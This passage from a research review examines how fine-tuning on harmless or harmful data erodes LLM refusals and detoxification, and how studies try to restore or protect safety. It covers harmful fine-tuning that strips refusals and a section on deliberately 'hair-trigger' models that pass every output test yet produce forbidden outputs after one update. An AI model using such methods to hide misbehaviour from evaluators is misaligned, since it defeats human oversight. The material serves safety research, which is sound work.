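The share of the toxicity reduction that is lost in fine-tuning also depends on how one measures the original reduction. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger reduction for the same Llama model. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 20.33% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 2.58% for the aligned version, whereas on Hawkins and colleagues' random prompts, toxicity fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. The newer study scored outputs with Perspective, and toxicity probability normally also picks up abuse that the model can produce but that is not its most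 likely output. Nobody has reported how fine-tuning on Dolly changes toxicity on that measure.

### Fine-tuned models in circulation

Hawkins and colleagues also tested twelve fine-tuned models that other people had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They chose two popular variants of each aligned model. Users had downloaded the selected models more than 60,000 times in total in the previous month.

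Fine-tuning on harmless data had inconsistent effects on toxicity. Toxicity rose from 3.5% to 10.0% in a variant of Phi-3-mini and from 1.1% to 6.7% in a variant of Gemma-2B, but four of the twelve variants were slightly less toxic than the aligned models they came from. On the severe prompts, toxicity was 7.2% for the original Llama-3.1-8B, 10.2% for a variant made for Chinese, and 5.7% for one made for German.

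Two of the variants were meant to refuse less. The Llama-2 variant was toxic in 10.0% of its outputs, up from 6.3%, while the Gemma-2-2B variant was toxic in 0.8%, barely above the original's 0.6%. If the change to Gemma worked as intended, a model can refuse less without becoming much more toxic.

These results are observations of released models, not experiments. The researchers did not fully know what data or methods the makers had used, so some of the training sets may have contained toxic text. None of the makers had published a safety evaluation. The results still show that people were using models that differed a good deal in toxicity from the originals, and that they had not been warned.

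### Compliance after harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that harmless data also weakens refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over ordinary datasets, then tested them with the same 330 harmful requests and GPT-4 judge they had used in their runs on harmful examples. One of these datasets, LLaVA-Instruct, is used to train models to talk about images.

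| Model | Dataset | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The increases were far smaller than the 80 to 90 points that a hundred harmful examples produced. In every run, safety declined most on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, none of which requires abusive language.

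Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Dolly, and Hawkins and colleagues used the same aligned model and dataset in their toxicity study. Compliance rose twentyfold in the first study, but toxicity did not rise in the second. Although Qi and colleagues adjusted all the weights and Hawkins and colleagues used LoRA, the contrast suggests that a model's refusals and its tone can fail separately.

Newer models show the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass over Dolly brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.30 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale, and aligned versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters to 0.20 and 0.22. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harmful compliance rose in three models from different families. It rose by 30 to 42 percentage points after fine-tuning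 on Dolly. After Alpaca, which is more than three times as large, it rose by 18 points in the smallest model, 5 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and not at all in Gemma-3-12B. The content of harmless data therefore matters more than the amount, and Dolly may be an unusually damaging choice, which is a reason for caution about the toxicity study, since it used no other dataset.

### A hundred harmless examples

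The toxicity study shows that fine-tuning on fifteen thousand harmless records can undo detoxification, but it doesn't support the idea that a handful is enough.

The evidence on smaller sets covers only compliance with harmful requests. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from each of two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and tested it on the 520 requests in AdvBench. Harmful compliance rose from zero to 13.0% with Alpaca and 8.2% with Dolly, compared with 34.6% and 44.8% after training on the full datasets. These are averages over five runs, which varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points for the Alpaca figure.

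Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-sample test on the same model in *Benign Samples Matter!* and found no clear effect. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, the model scored 1.18 before training and 1.13 or 1.21 after, depending on the dataset. Training on the full datasets raised the score to only 1.38 and 1.61. The quality of the model's ordinary answers fell more than its safety did, from 5.40 to 3.61 or lower on a standard benchmark. The two teams used different requests and judges, which may explain the disagreement. A hundred harmless examples chosen at random seem to weaken refusals only slightly, and sometimes not at all.

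Some sets of a hundred examples can weaken refusals much more than others. Both teams found harmless-looking subsets that weakened them about as much as a hundred openly harmful examples did, and in He and colleagues' study some raised compliance with harmful requests above 50%. The number of examples is evidently a poor guide to the damage. None of these experiments measured toxicity, so it is unknown whether a hundred harmless examples can bring back offensive language.

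### Forgetting, conflict or style

Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for the damage. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that learns a new task overwrites what it had learned for an old one. The other is that helpfulness conflicts with caution, so training that rewards answering every question makes the model less likely to refuse any. Later researchers added a third explanation, that models connect the style of a request with whether it is safe to answer.

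In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) argued that fine-tuning makes models less safe because they forget their safety training. They treated safety training as the old task and applied general machine-learning methods for preventing forgetting. Some of these methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task, and others replay stored examples of it. When the models were trained on harmless mathematics, sentiment classification and programming data, these methods consistently left them less compliant with harmful requests than ordinary fine-tuning did. This is weaker evidence for forgetting than it seems, because keeping a model close to its aligned state, or training it again on safety examples, should help whatever the cause of the damage.

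Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones their small Llama model had written. Training on its own answers raised the model's harmful compliance far less than training on the original answers. The larger increase therefore requires something new in the data, not just the act of fine-tuning. However, a model already predicts its own answers well, so its weights presumably change less, which confounds the comparison. The paper also describes its two open models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions. If the researchers used base models, part of the rise in compliance would reflect a model learning to follow instructions, not the loss of any safeguard.

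Random drift of the weights is also a poor explanation. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) finds that loss of alignment would be rare if fine-tuning moved a model in directions unrelated to safety. In practice, it is common and fast, and it depends on the task. The paper cites one experiment in which altering a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect. If this is forgetting, it is directed, with the new data changing the same parts of the model that the safety training had adjusted. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) is consistent with this, since it found greater damage when the harmless data resembled the data used for alignment.

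Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for a conflict. They reasoned that harmful examples do damage by training a model to answer requests it would have refused, and that harmless examples could do the same if the model initially refused them. They built four datasets of a hundred harmless examples with identical answers, which differed in how often the aligned Llama-3.1-8B initially refused. As the initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 on the 1-to-5 scale. Training on the ordinary versions of the same examples left the score at 1.00.

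A high initial refusal rate was not enough to make a dataset damaging. The model initially refused 91% and 94% of the examples in two other datasets, but fine-tuning led to a harmful compliance rate of 69% with the first and 5% with the second. In the second, a superficial cue marked the examples, and the model could apparently learn to answer when the cue was present without becoming less cautious elsewhere. Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once, but differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

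This account could also explain why ordinary datasets do modest damage and why larger ones sometimes do more. Before training, the aligned Llama refused about 3% of a sample of ordinary Alpaca instructions. At that rate, a random hundred examples would contain about three that train it to answer a request it would have refused, and a dataset of 15,000 would contain about 450. But Wang and colleagues found that ordinary Alpaca data left all three of their models close to where they started, so a few per cent may often be too few to matter.

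The evidence that style matters comes from two experiments that held content fixed. In the first, He and colleagues changed only the layout of the answers in their random sample, and compliance with harmful requests rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. In the second, Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a thousand harmless instructions that all asked for the same form of writing, such as a poem. Compliance with harmful requests rose most when those requests asked for the same form as the training data, and least when the training data mixed many forms. Before any fine-tuning, 32 of the 36 models they tested were more likely to comply with a harmful request when it specified a form than when it named only the harmful topic.

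These explanations are compatible. A model can learn to answer prompts in a particular style without hesitation, and directed forgetting may be how that learning appears in the weights. But the explanations all concern compliance, and some apply to tone better than others. Style matching is the least promising explanation for the rise in toxicity, because half a sentence of web abuse looks nothing like a Dolly instruction. A conflict is more plausible if aligned models often avoid toxicity by declining to continue a hostile sentence, because training them always to answer would then remove that protection. Hawkins and colleagues did not record how many of the original continuations were such refusals. Forgetting predicts the results well for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B but poorly for the other two models.

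One result does support the machinery claim, at least for harmful answers. The 2026 study that found damage from Dolly in newer models also fine-tuned copies of the models after removing weights involved in producing harmful content. After the same training, the pruned copies scored 88% lower on harmfulness in the Llama model and 32% lower in the largest Qwen model. If harmless data had taught the models to be harmful from scratch, removing those weights should have made less difference.

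### How far to trust small changes

Safety scores after fine-tuning are sensitive to details that look unimportant. Fraser and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned model five times, with some randomness in its word choice, and the scores varied more than they had before fine-tuning. Scores also differed between training runs that varied only in the random seed. More randomness in word choice made their Llama models more compliant on average but had no clear effect on their Mistral models.

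The length of training can reverse the conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four aligned models for five passes over harmless datasets. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model was worse on average. Fraser and colleagues had instead found that the damage persisted or grew with further passes. Hawkins and colleagues stopped after one pass, so they may have measured toxicity near a temporary peak.

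Some apparent damage is measurement error. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on questions with one-letter or yes-or-no answers, the models also began to answer harmful requests this way. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Even for coherent replies, its ratings did not track those of a second judge that measured only compliance, so the choice of judge could change a researcher's conclusions about a model.

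Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's harmful compliance while making some of its replies more abusive. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer harmful requests, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards. But when it did answer requests for hate speech, some replies were more abusive than any from the original model, so a refusal benchmark would have shown only an improvement.

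The toxicity study is partly protected against these problems because it used many prompts and no randomness in word choice. The eight- to tenfold rises in the two Gemma models are also too large to put down to an unlucky seed. But each model came from a single training run, so the smaller effects are less certain. If another run of Llama-3.1-8B gave a toxicity rate one percentage point lower or higher, the share of the reduction lost would be 59% or 114% instead of 86%. For Gemma-2-2B, the same change would give 73% or 107%. Llama-2's half-point fall could easily be a small rise in another run.

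## Restoring safe behaviour with few examples, and attempts to make it last

The idea that alignment is a thin layer rests largely on how quickly fine-tuning undoes it, but safe behaviour can also be restored quickly. A single safety example can bring back refusals in a model trained on a thousand harmful examples. If safe behaviour took much longer to restore than to lose, that would suggest the harmful behaviour lies deeper. Other researchers have tried to prevent later fine-tuning from weakening refusals, with partial success.

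### One safety example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five aligned models on 100 harmful examples each. They then trained each model repeatedly on one safety example, a harmful request paired with a refusal. The table gives the harmful compliance rate on the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues compiled.

| Model | Originally | After 100 harmful examples | After the safety example |
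|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so GPT-4.1 received ten. In the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen models, one example restored safe behaviour about as well after fine-tuning on 500 or 1,000 harmful examples as after 100. It also worked when the harmful examples were mixed into ordinary training data, and it lowered performance on the ordinary task by at most 0.3 percentage points. The 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 all recovered within ten passes over the example.

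The choice of example matters, and the researchers used a search algorithm to pick theirs from 256 candidates. In Llama-2, any of three general refusals cut compliance from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but refusals specific to one category of harm left it between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware). Adding more safety examples improved safety only slightly and made the models worse at their tasks.

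Mistral complied with 23.6% of the requests before the harmful training and 16.4% after training on the safety example, which suggests that the example taught the model to refuse more than it originally did, rather than simply cancelling the harmful training. The tests of usefulness covered database queries, mathematics, summaries, academic questions and general conversation, so they would probably miss a model that had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The study also measured safety only by compliance, so it gives no evidence about whether an abusive tone can be corrected with as few examples.

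To explain why one example is enough, Zhang, He and colleagues examined its gradient, the set of weight changes that would most quickly make the refusal more probable. The gradient for each weight matrix can be split into independent directions with sizes $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and the share of the total contained in the largest $k$ is

$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}$$

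In the four open models, the top 20 directions, out of thousands, held between 86% and 95% of the total. Different refusals also required similar changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gradient for one general refusal had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 with the average gradient over the whole safety set. Changing the weights along only 20 to 50 of these directions restored most or all of the original refusals. The researchers conclude that the safety correction is simple enough that one example can supply nearly all of it.

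The concentration of the gradient is weaker evidence than it looks, because each token adds at most one direction to a weight matrix's gradient, so any short text produces a concentrated gradient. The overlap between refusals is more informative, though refusals also share a lot of wording. Comparing refusals with equally short harmless answers would show how much of the pattern is specific to safety.

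### A harder return

Realignment was less successful in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared six fine-tuning methods for making models unsafe and for making them safe again. The study tested the models on 1,900 unsafe questions and classified each answer by a majority vote of three automatic judges. With the most data-efficient method, 13 harmful examples greatly increased unsafe answers in three of the four models. The fourth, Gemma 2, resisted every method but one.

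The researchers then tried to realign Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 using hundreds of examples that paired a preferred reply with a rejected one, but this only partly worked. DPO usually restored the most safety, but it made Llama noticeably less capable. Gemma 2 had mostly resisted the harmful training, and some of the realignment methods made it less safe.

They also put Llama 3.1 through five alternating rounds of harmful and safe training. With each round, the model came out somewhat less harmful after the harmful training and somewhat less safe after the safety training. Its general ability declined modestly. Each round evidently had some lasting effect, so the training did not simply switch the model between two intact sets of behaviour. However, this result comes from one model trained with one method.

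The two studies may differ because their safety data trained different behaviour. Refusal examples train the model to respond to every harmful request in one simple way. In preference data, the better reply only has to be less harmful than the alternative, and it may not be a refusal. Restoring refusals may therefore take fewer examples than restoring good judgement.

### The symmetry argument

Some people infer from the 2023 experiments that alignment never removed harmful behaviour, because a few examples brought it back. By the same reasoning, harmful fine-tuning does not remove safe behaviour, because one example brings refusals back.

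Both conclusions can be true. A network could keep the means to comply and the means to refuse, with fine-tuning determining which it uses. The claim that the components behind offensive text survive alignment therefore still stands. But because a few examples can restore either behaviour, the results undermine the picture of a harmful "real" model under a safe disguise. Although the base model came first and learned from far more text, the speed of recovery gives no reason to call one behaviour deep and the other superficial.

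Recovery from a single safety example is doubtful evidence that safety survived harmful fine-tuning. LIMA had no earlier alignment to recover, yet it learned to respond safely to most sensitive prompts from 13 examples of refusal, perhaps helped by refusals in its pretraining data. Showing that safety survived would require training a never-aligned model on the same safety example and checking whether it learned more slowly. Some experiments do suggest that earlier alignment speeds up re-alignment.

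Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that harmful fine-tuning can destroy a safeguard. They decoded the activity in Gemma 2's intermediate layers into words as the model processed a harmful request. Before the harmful fine-tuning, words of apology appeared in the later layers. These words remained after one of the methods that failed to make the model unsafe, but harmful words replaced them after the method that succeeded. The researchers call this a complete overwriting of the safeguard, but they illustrate it with a single request, and the decoded words can't show whether the components behind the refusals were gone or only inactive. Further training could partly realign the same model.

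The symmetry argument doesn't apply as well to fine-tuning on harmless data. A safety example teaches refusal directly, whereas training on Dolly undid most of Gemma-2-2B's detoxification in Hawkins and colleagues' study even though Dolly contains almost no abuse. Zhang, He and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which a model that had learned to comply with harmful requests would begin refusing again after training on Dolly. Harmless examples have re-aligned models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, but it is unclear whether they would do the same for a model trained directly on harmful requests. No one has reported whether training on one polite reply to an abusive prompt would reduce Gemma's toxicity again.

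### Protecting refusals during later training

If safety depends on a few simple features of a model's output, then preserving those features during later fine-tuning might preserve safety. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tried this with individual tokens. They had an aligned model answer harmful questions, then compared how probable the aligned model and its base model found each token $v$ at every position in the answers. For a question $x$ and the part of the answer already written, $y_{<t}$, the average difference is

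$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big]$$

They called the 50 tokens with the largest differences *safety tokens*. Most of the top ten are ordinary words or punctuation, such as "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma.

To test whether these 50 safety tokens matter, the researchers changed their probabilities in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B without training it. Making the tokens more probable cut harmful compliance from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had little effect. This suggests that a base model differs very little from one that refuses, although some of the "safe" replies may have been garbled text. Blocking the safety tokens raised compliance only to 41.5%, but a base model has little safety training to lose.

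During fine-tuning, the method penalises the model for departing from the original aligned model's probabilities on the safety tokens, and leaves it mostly free to change the rest. A harmful training answer can distort these reference probabilities, because the aligned model is less likely to refuse once it is given the start of a harmful answer. The method therefore also computes the reference probabilities without the user's request, and gives these more weight when the training example appears harmful.

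The researchers fine-tuned four aligned models on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Model | Task | Originally | Ordinary fine-tuning | With token protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 7.0% | 94.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentiment | 7.0% | 95.0% | 20.5% |
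| Qwen2.5-7B | News topics | 7.0% | 95.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 9.5% | 87.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics | 16.0% | 77.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Mathematics | 0.0% | 86.0% | 14.5% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, task accuracy ranged from 3.1 points lower to 4.0 points higher. The protection is substantial but incomplete, since the Qwen and Gemma models still complied much more often than before.

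Most of the improvement came from computing the reference without the request, which kept harmful examples from corrupting it. Focusing on the safety tokens helped less. With a penalty on changes to all tokens, compliance on the news task was 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered it to 69.0%, and giving more weight to the most important ones lowered it to 51.5%. Also computing the reference without the request lowered it to 10.5%.

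The method has had little testing on entirely harmless data. Wang, Shi and colleagues report one such comparison, on news topics, but ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so there was almost no damage to prevent. The method may also be poorly suited to preserving a polite tone. It protects words that alignment made more common in replies to harmful questions, but it does nothing directly to keep insults unlikely, which a polite model must also do.

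### Leaving out damaging examples

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, worked only with harmless data and looked for the examples in it that do the most damage. For each example, they calculated the size of the gradient,

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i) \rVert$$

where $L$ is the model's error on answer $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A large gradient means that the example calls for a large change to the model. The researchers then fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 Dolly records, chosen for large gradients, for gradients near the median, or at random.

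In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the large-gradient records, 12.7% with random ones and 5.8% with the middle group. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 3.2% to 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%, respectively. This helps explain why the number of harmless examples poorly predicts the damage they do.

They next trained three models on four harmless tasks in turn: Dolly, mathematics, medical multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension. At each stage, their method used only examples with gradients near the median. Averaged over the stages, compliance was 10.2% instead of 36.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, 18.3% instead of 44.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 6.0% instead of 16.6% in Qwen3-4B. Random selection helped much less, so training on fewer examples explains only part of the benefit. Capping the size of each update had little effect in Qwen2.5-7B. The median-gradient method kept task performance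 about the same or improved it, but needed 51% more computation. Using the examples with the smallest gradients preserved even more safety, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

The study also gives some indirect evidence that fine-tuning brings back the base model's own way of being offensive. After training on large-gradient examples, both models' outputs were closer to those of their base models than after training on the middle group. But Llama was still much closer to its aligned version (a distance of 0.14) than to its base model (0.51). These distances compare outputs in general, so they don't show that any particular insult became more likely.

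Short answers are a likely reason for the large gradients. Answers in the large-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group, and many of the tasks asked for a category or a brief fact. Bach and colleagues explain that aligned models tend to be verbose and have to change a lot to become terse. Short answers also make the safety results harder to interpret. Llama Guard was used to judge safety here too, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it often rates meaningless one-letter replies to harmful requests as unsafe. Some of the apparent damage to safety may therefore come from the model answering everything too briefly.

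Both methods protect a model only when the person fine-tuning it uses them. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can impose them on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use ordinary training instead. The methods leave the original aligned model no less fragile, so they don't show that post-training can make alignment durable. Attempts to build resistance into the weights after pretraining have fared badly against determined tampering, including in the five hardened models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Other researchers have tried to build in resistance during pretraining.

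### Same outputs, different response to training

Testing a model's outputs cannot prove that its safe behaviour will survive later updates. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that two models can give the same answer to every possible input and still respond very differently to the same update.

A network with only two weights and output $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ shows how this can happen. The settings $w_1 = 1, w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 = 10, w_2 = 0.1$ give identical outputs. But when a small training step adjusts both weights, the output moves by an amount proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The same training example therefore moves the second network's output about fifty times as far.

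The proof extends this to matrices. Two successive layers $W_2 W_1$ compute the same function as $(W_2 A)(A^{-1} W_1)$ for any invertible matrix $A$. Bakman and colleagues prove that, for almost any update data and any forbidden output, one can choose $A$ so that a single training step on that data makes the network produce that output. With $h$ hidden units, the same step can make it produce up to $h - 1$ forbidden outputs at once. No test of the network's outputs before the update can detect this, however many questions it includes.

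The formal proof covers a simplified case in which the network's last two layers are linear, only those layers change, the output is a single number, and training minimises squared error. It also assumes that the network makes some error on the update data, and that those data are not entirely unrelated to the forbidden input in the network's internal representation. Because the matrix $A$ depends on the update data and the step size, the theorem shows that every update has some model it would break, which is much weaker than showing that one model would break under every update. It also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

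To show that language models can behave this way, the researchers deliberately trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. One training step on harmless Alpaca examples cut the fragile Llama's rate of safe responses to AdvBench requests from 95.4% to 8.5%, and the fragile Mistral's from 94.8% to 4.4%. The ordinary Llama barely changed, and the ordinary Mistral went from 85.2% to 80.9%. In a separate summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues report that the failure persists over hundreds of update steps. It depends on step size, however, since they could not produce a working fragile model with the smallest of the three step sizes they tried.

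Their theory predicts that larger models can hide more misbehaviour. They tested this by training a single 3-billion-parameter model to reveal random sequences after an update, and found that the number of sequences it could hide grew roughly in line with the size of the LoRA matrices. This supports the mathematics, but the experiment did not compare small and large models.

Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such extreme fragility is common in normal training, and their own ordinary models are evidence against it. But their result shows that a model that never produces an insult in testing may still be one update away from doing so again, so a low toxicity score does not prove that the model has lost the ability. To find out whether it has, researchers have to examine the weights or test the model after further training.

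Testing after further training can also miss problems, because it covers only the updates that someone tries. When the researchers updated the fragile Llama on Dolly instead of Alpaca, the share of safe responses to AdvBench still fell to 22.3%. With school mathematics it was 92.3%, so a developer who had tried only mathematics would have concluded that the model was safe to fine-tune.

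## What detoxification changes inside the network

A toxicity score cannot show whether alignment has removed the parts of a network that produce abuse, so some researchers have looked for those parts directly. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, which made tone simpler to study because no refusals could hide the toxicity. They found that DPO more than halved the model's toxicity but barely changed the components that produce it. Later papers often cite this result as evidence that alignment hides offensive language without removing it.

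### How GPT-2 produces a toxic word

GPT-2 medium represents each input token as a list of 1,024 numbers, called the *residual stream*, which passes through 24 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. Both steps add their output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction become more probable.

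The feed-forward network in each layer has 4,096 neurons. Neuron $i$ has a *key vector* $k_i$ and a *value vector* $v_i$, and for a residual stream $x$ the network's output is

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$$

The number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero, so a neuron is active when the residual stream points in a similar direction to its key vector. The neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ is its value vector. If a token has the vector $e$, this multiplies the token's odds by $\exp(m_i\, e \cdot v_i)$ relative to tokens that the neuron doesn't affect. A single value vector can therefore promote many related words.

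To find the neurons that promote abuse, Lee and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. They used 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The probe learned a single direction in the last layer's average residual stream that separates the two kinds of comment, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many of the comments were toxic, because if few were, a classifier that called every comment harmless would also do well.

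They then ranked all 98,304 value vectors by their cosine similarity to the probe, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Among the 128 most similar, some promoted swear words and others promoted insults such as "arrogant" and "coward".

The toxic directions affect what the model writes and do not merely correlate with toxic input. An intervention gave better evidence of this than the probe's accuracy. The researchers had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts that Gehman and colleagues had found to provoke extremely toxic text, and subtracted one toxic direction from the last layer's residual stream as the model wrote. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single value vector lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly on ordinary text, from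 21.7 to about 23.5.

### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues next applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and perplexity rose only to 23.3. All the model's weights, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values, but the toxic vectors' average activation on the same 1,199 prompts dropped.

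A small example shows how an activation can drop when the neuron itself stays the same. Suppose that the residual stream has only two numbers, $x = (5, 4)$, and that $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. One neuron promotes a rude word and has the key $(1, -1)$ and the value $(0, 3)$. A harmless neuron has the key $(1, 1)$ and the value $(1, 0)$. Their activations are

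$$m_{\text{rude}} = 5 - 4 = 1, \qquad m_{\text{harmless}} = 5 + 4 = 9$$

and together they add $1 \cdot (0,3) + 9 \cdot (1,0) = (9, 3)$. Now suppose that earlier layers shift the input by $(-0.5, 0.5)$, to $(4.5, 4.5)$. Then

$$m_{\text{rude}} = 4.5 - 4.5 = 0, \qquad m_{\text{harmless}} = 4.5 + 4.5 = 9$$

and the output is $(9, 0)$. The old and new inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.994, and the harmless neuron is exactly as active as before, but the rude word has lost all its support from this layer. If that word's vector is $(0, 1)$, the rude neuron had been multiplying its odds by $e^3$, or about 20.

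In GPT-2, much of the shift came from tiny changes to value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. They still contributed to it because the activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of exactly zero, and multiplying a change by a negative number reverses it. In the example above, a hundred inactive neurons, each with an activation of −0.1, would together produce the whole shift of $(-0.5, 0.5)$ if each of their value vectors changed by only $(0.05, -0.05)$.

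Lee and colleagues describe detoxification as learning an "offset" that bypasses the regions of the network's internal space where toxic neurons activate. They also reversed the effect, which returned the toxicity score to 0.458.

The researchers had used their probe to help generate the toxic continuations, so DPO trained the model against roughly the same direction in which they later looked for changes. This makes the result less surprising. Training against abuse written by people might have produced a different internal change.

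### A correction from larger models

If DPO works by making a few toxic neurons less active, then making only those neurons less active should have about the same effect. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) tested this on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. Andrew Lee, who led the original study, co-wrote the paper.

They applied DPO to each model. Then, in the original model, they changed only the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched a toxicity probe, setting each to its average activation after DPO. In a separate test, they did the same for every neuron that contributed less toxicity after DPO. The table gives toxicity on the same 1,199 prompts. The GPT-2 figures differ from the earlier ones because these were scored with Detoxify.

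| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect | All toxicity-reducing neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for about a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and much less in the other models. Under a stricter definition that includes only neurons whose value vectors clearly promote toxic words, each model had between 3 and 59 toxic neurons. These accounted for 20% of the effect in GPT-2 and under 2% in the other models.

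The remainder came from small changes spread across the whole network. To trace them, Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured how far each neuron's output pushed the residual stream in the probe's direction $w$:

$$t_i = m_i\, v_i \cdot \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

After DPO, the contribution to toxicity fell in 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and rose in the others. The overall reduction in toxicity was the difference between the total decrease and the total increase, both of which were large. The researchers sorted the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, by whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO.

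| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Becomes less negative | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

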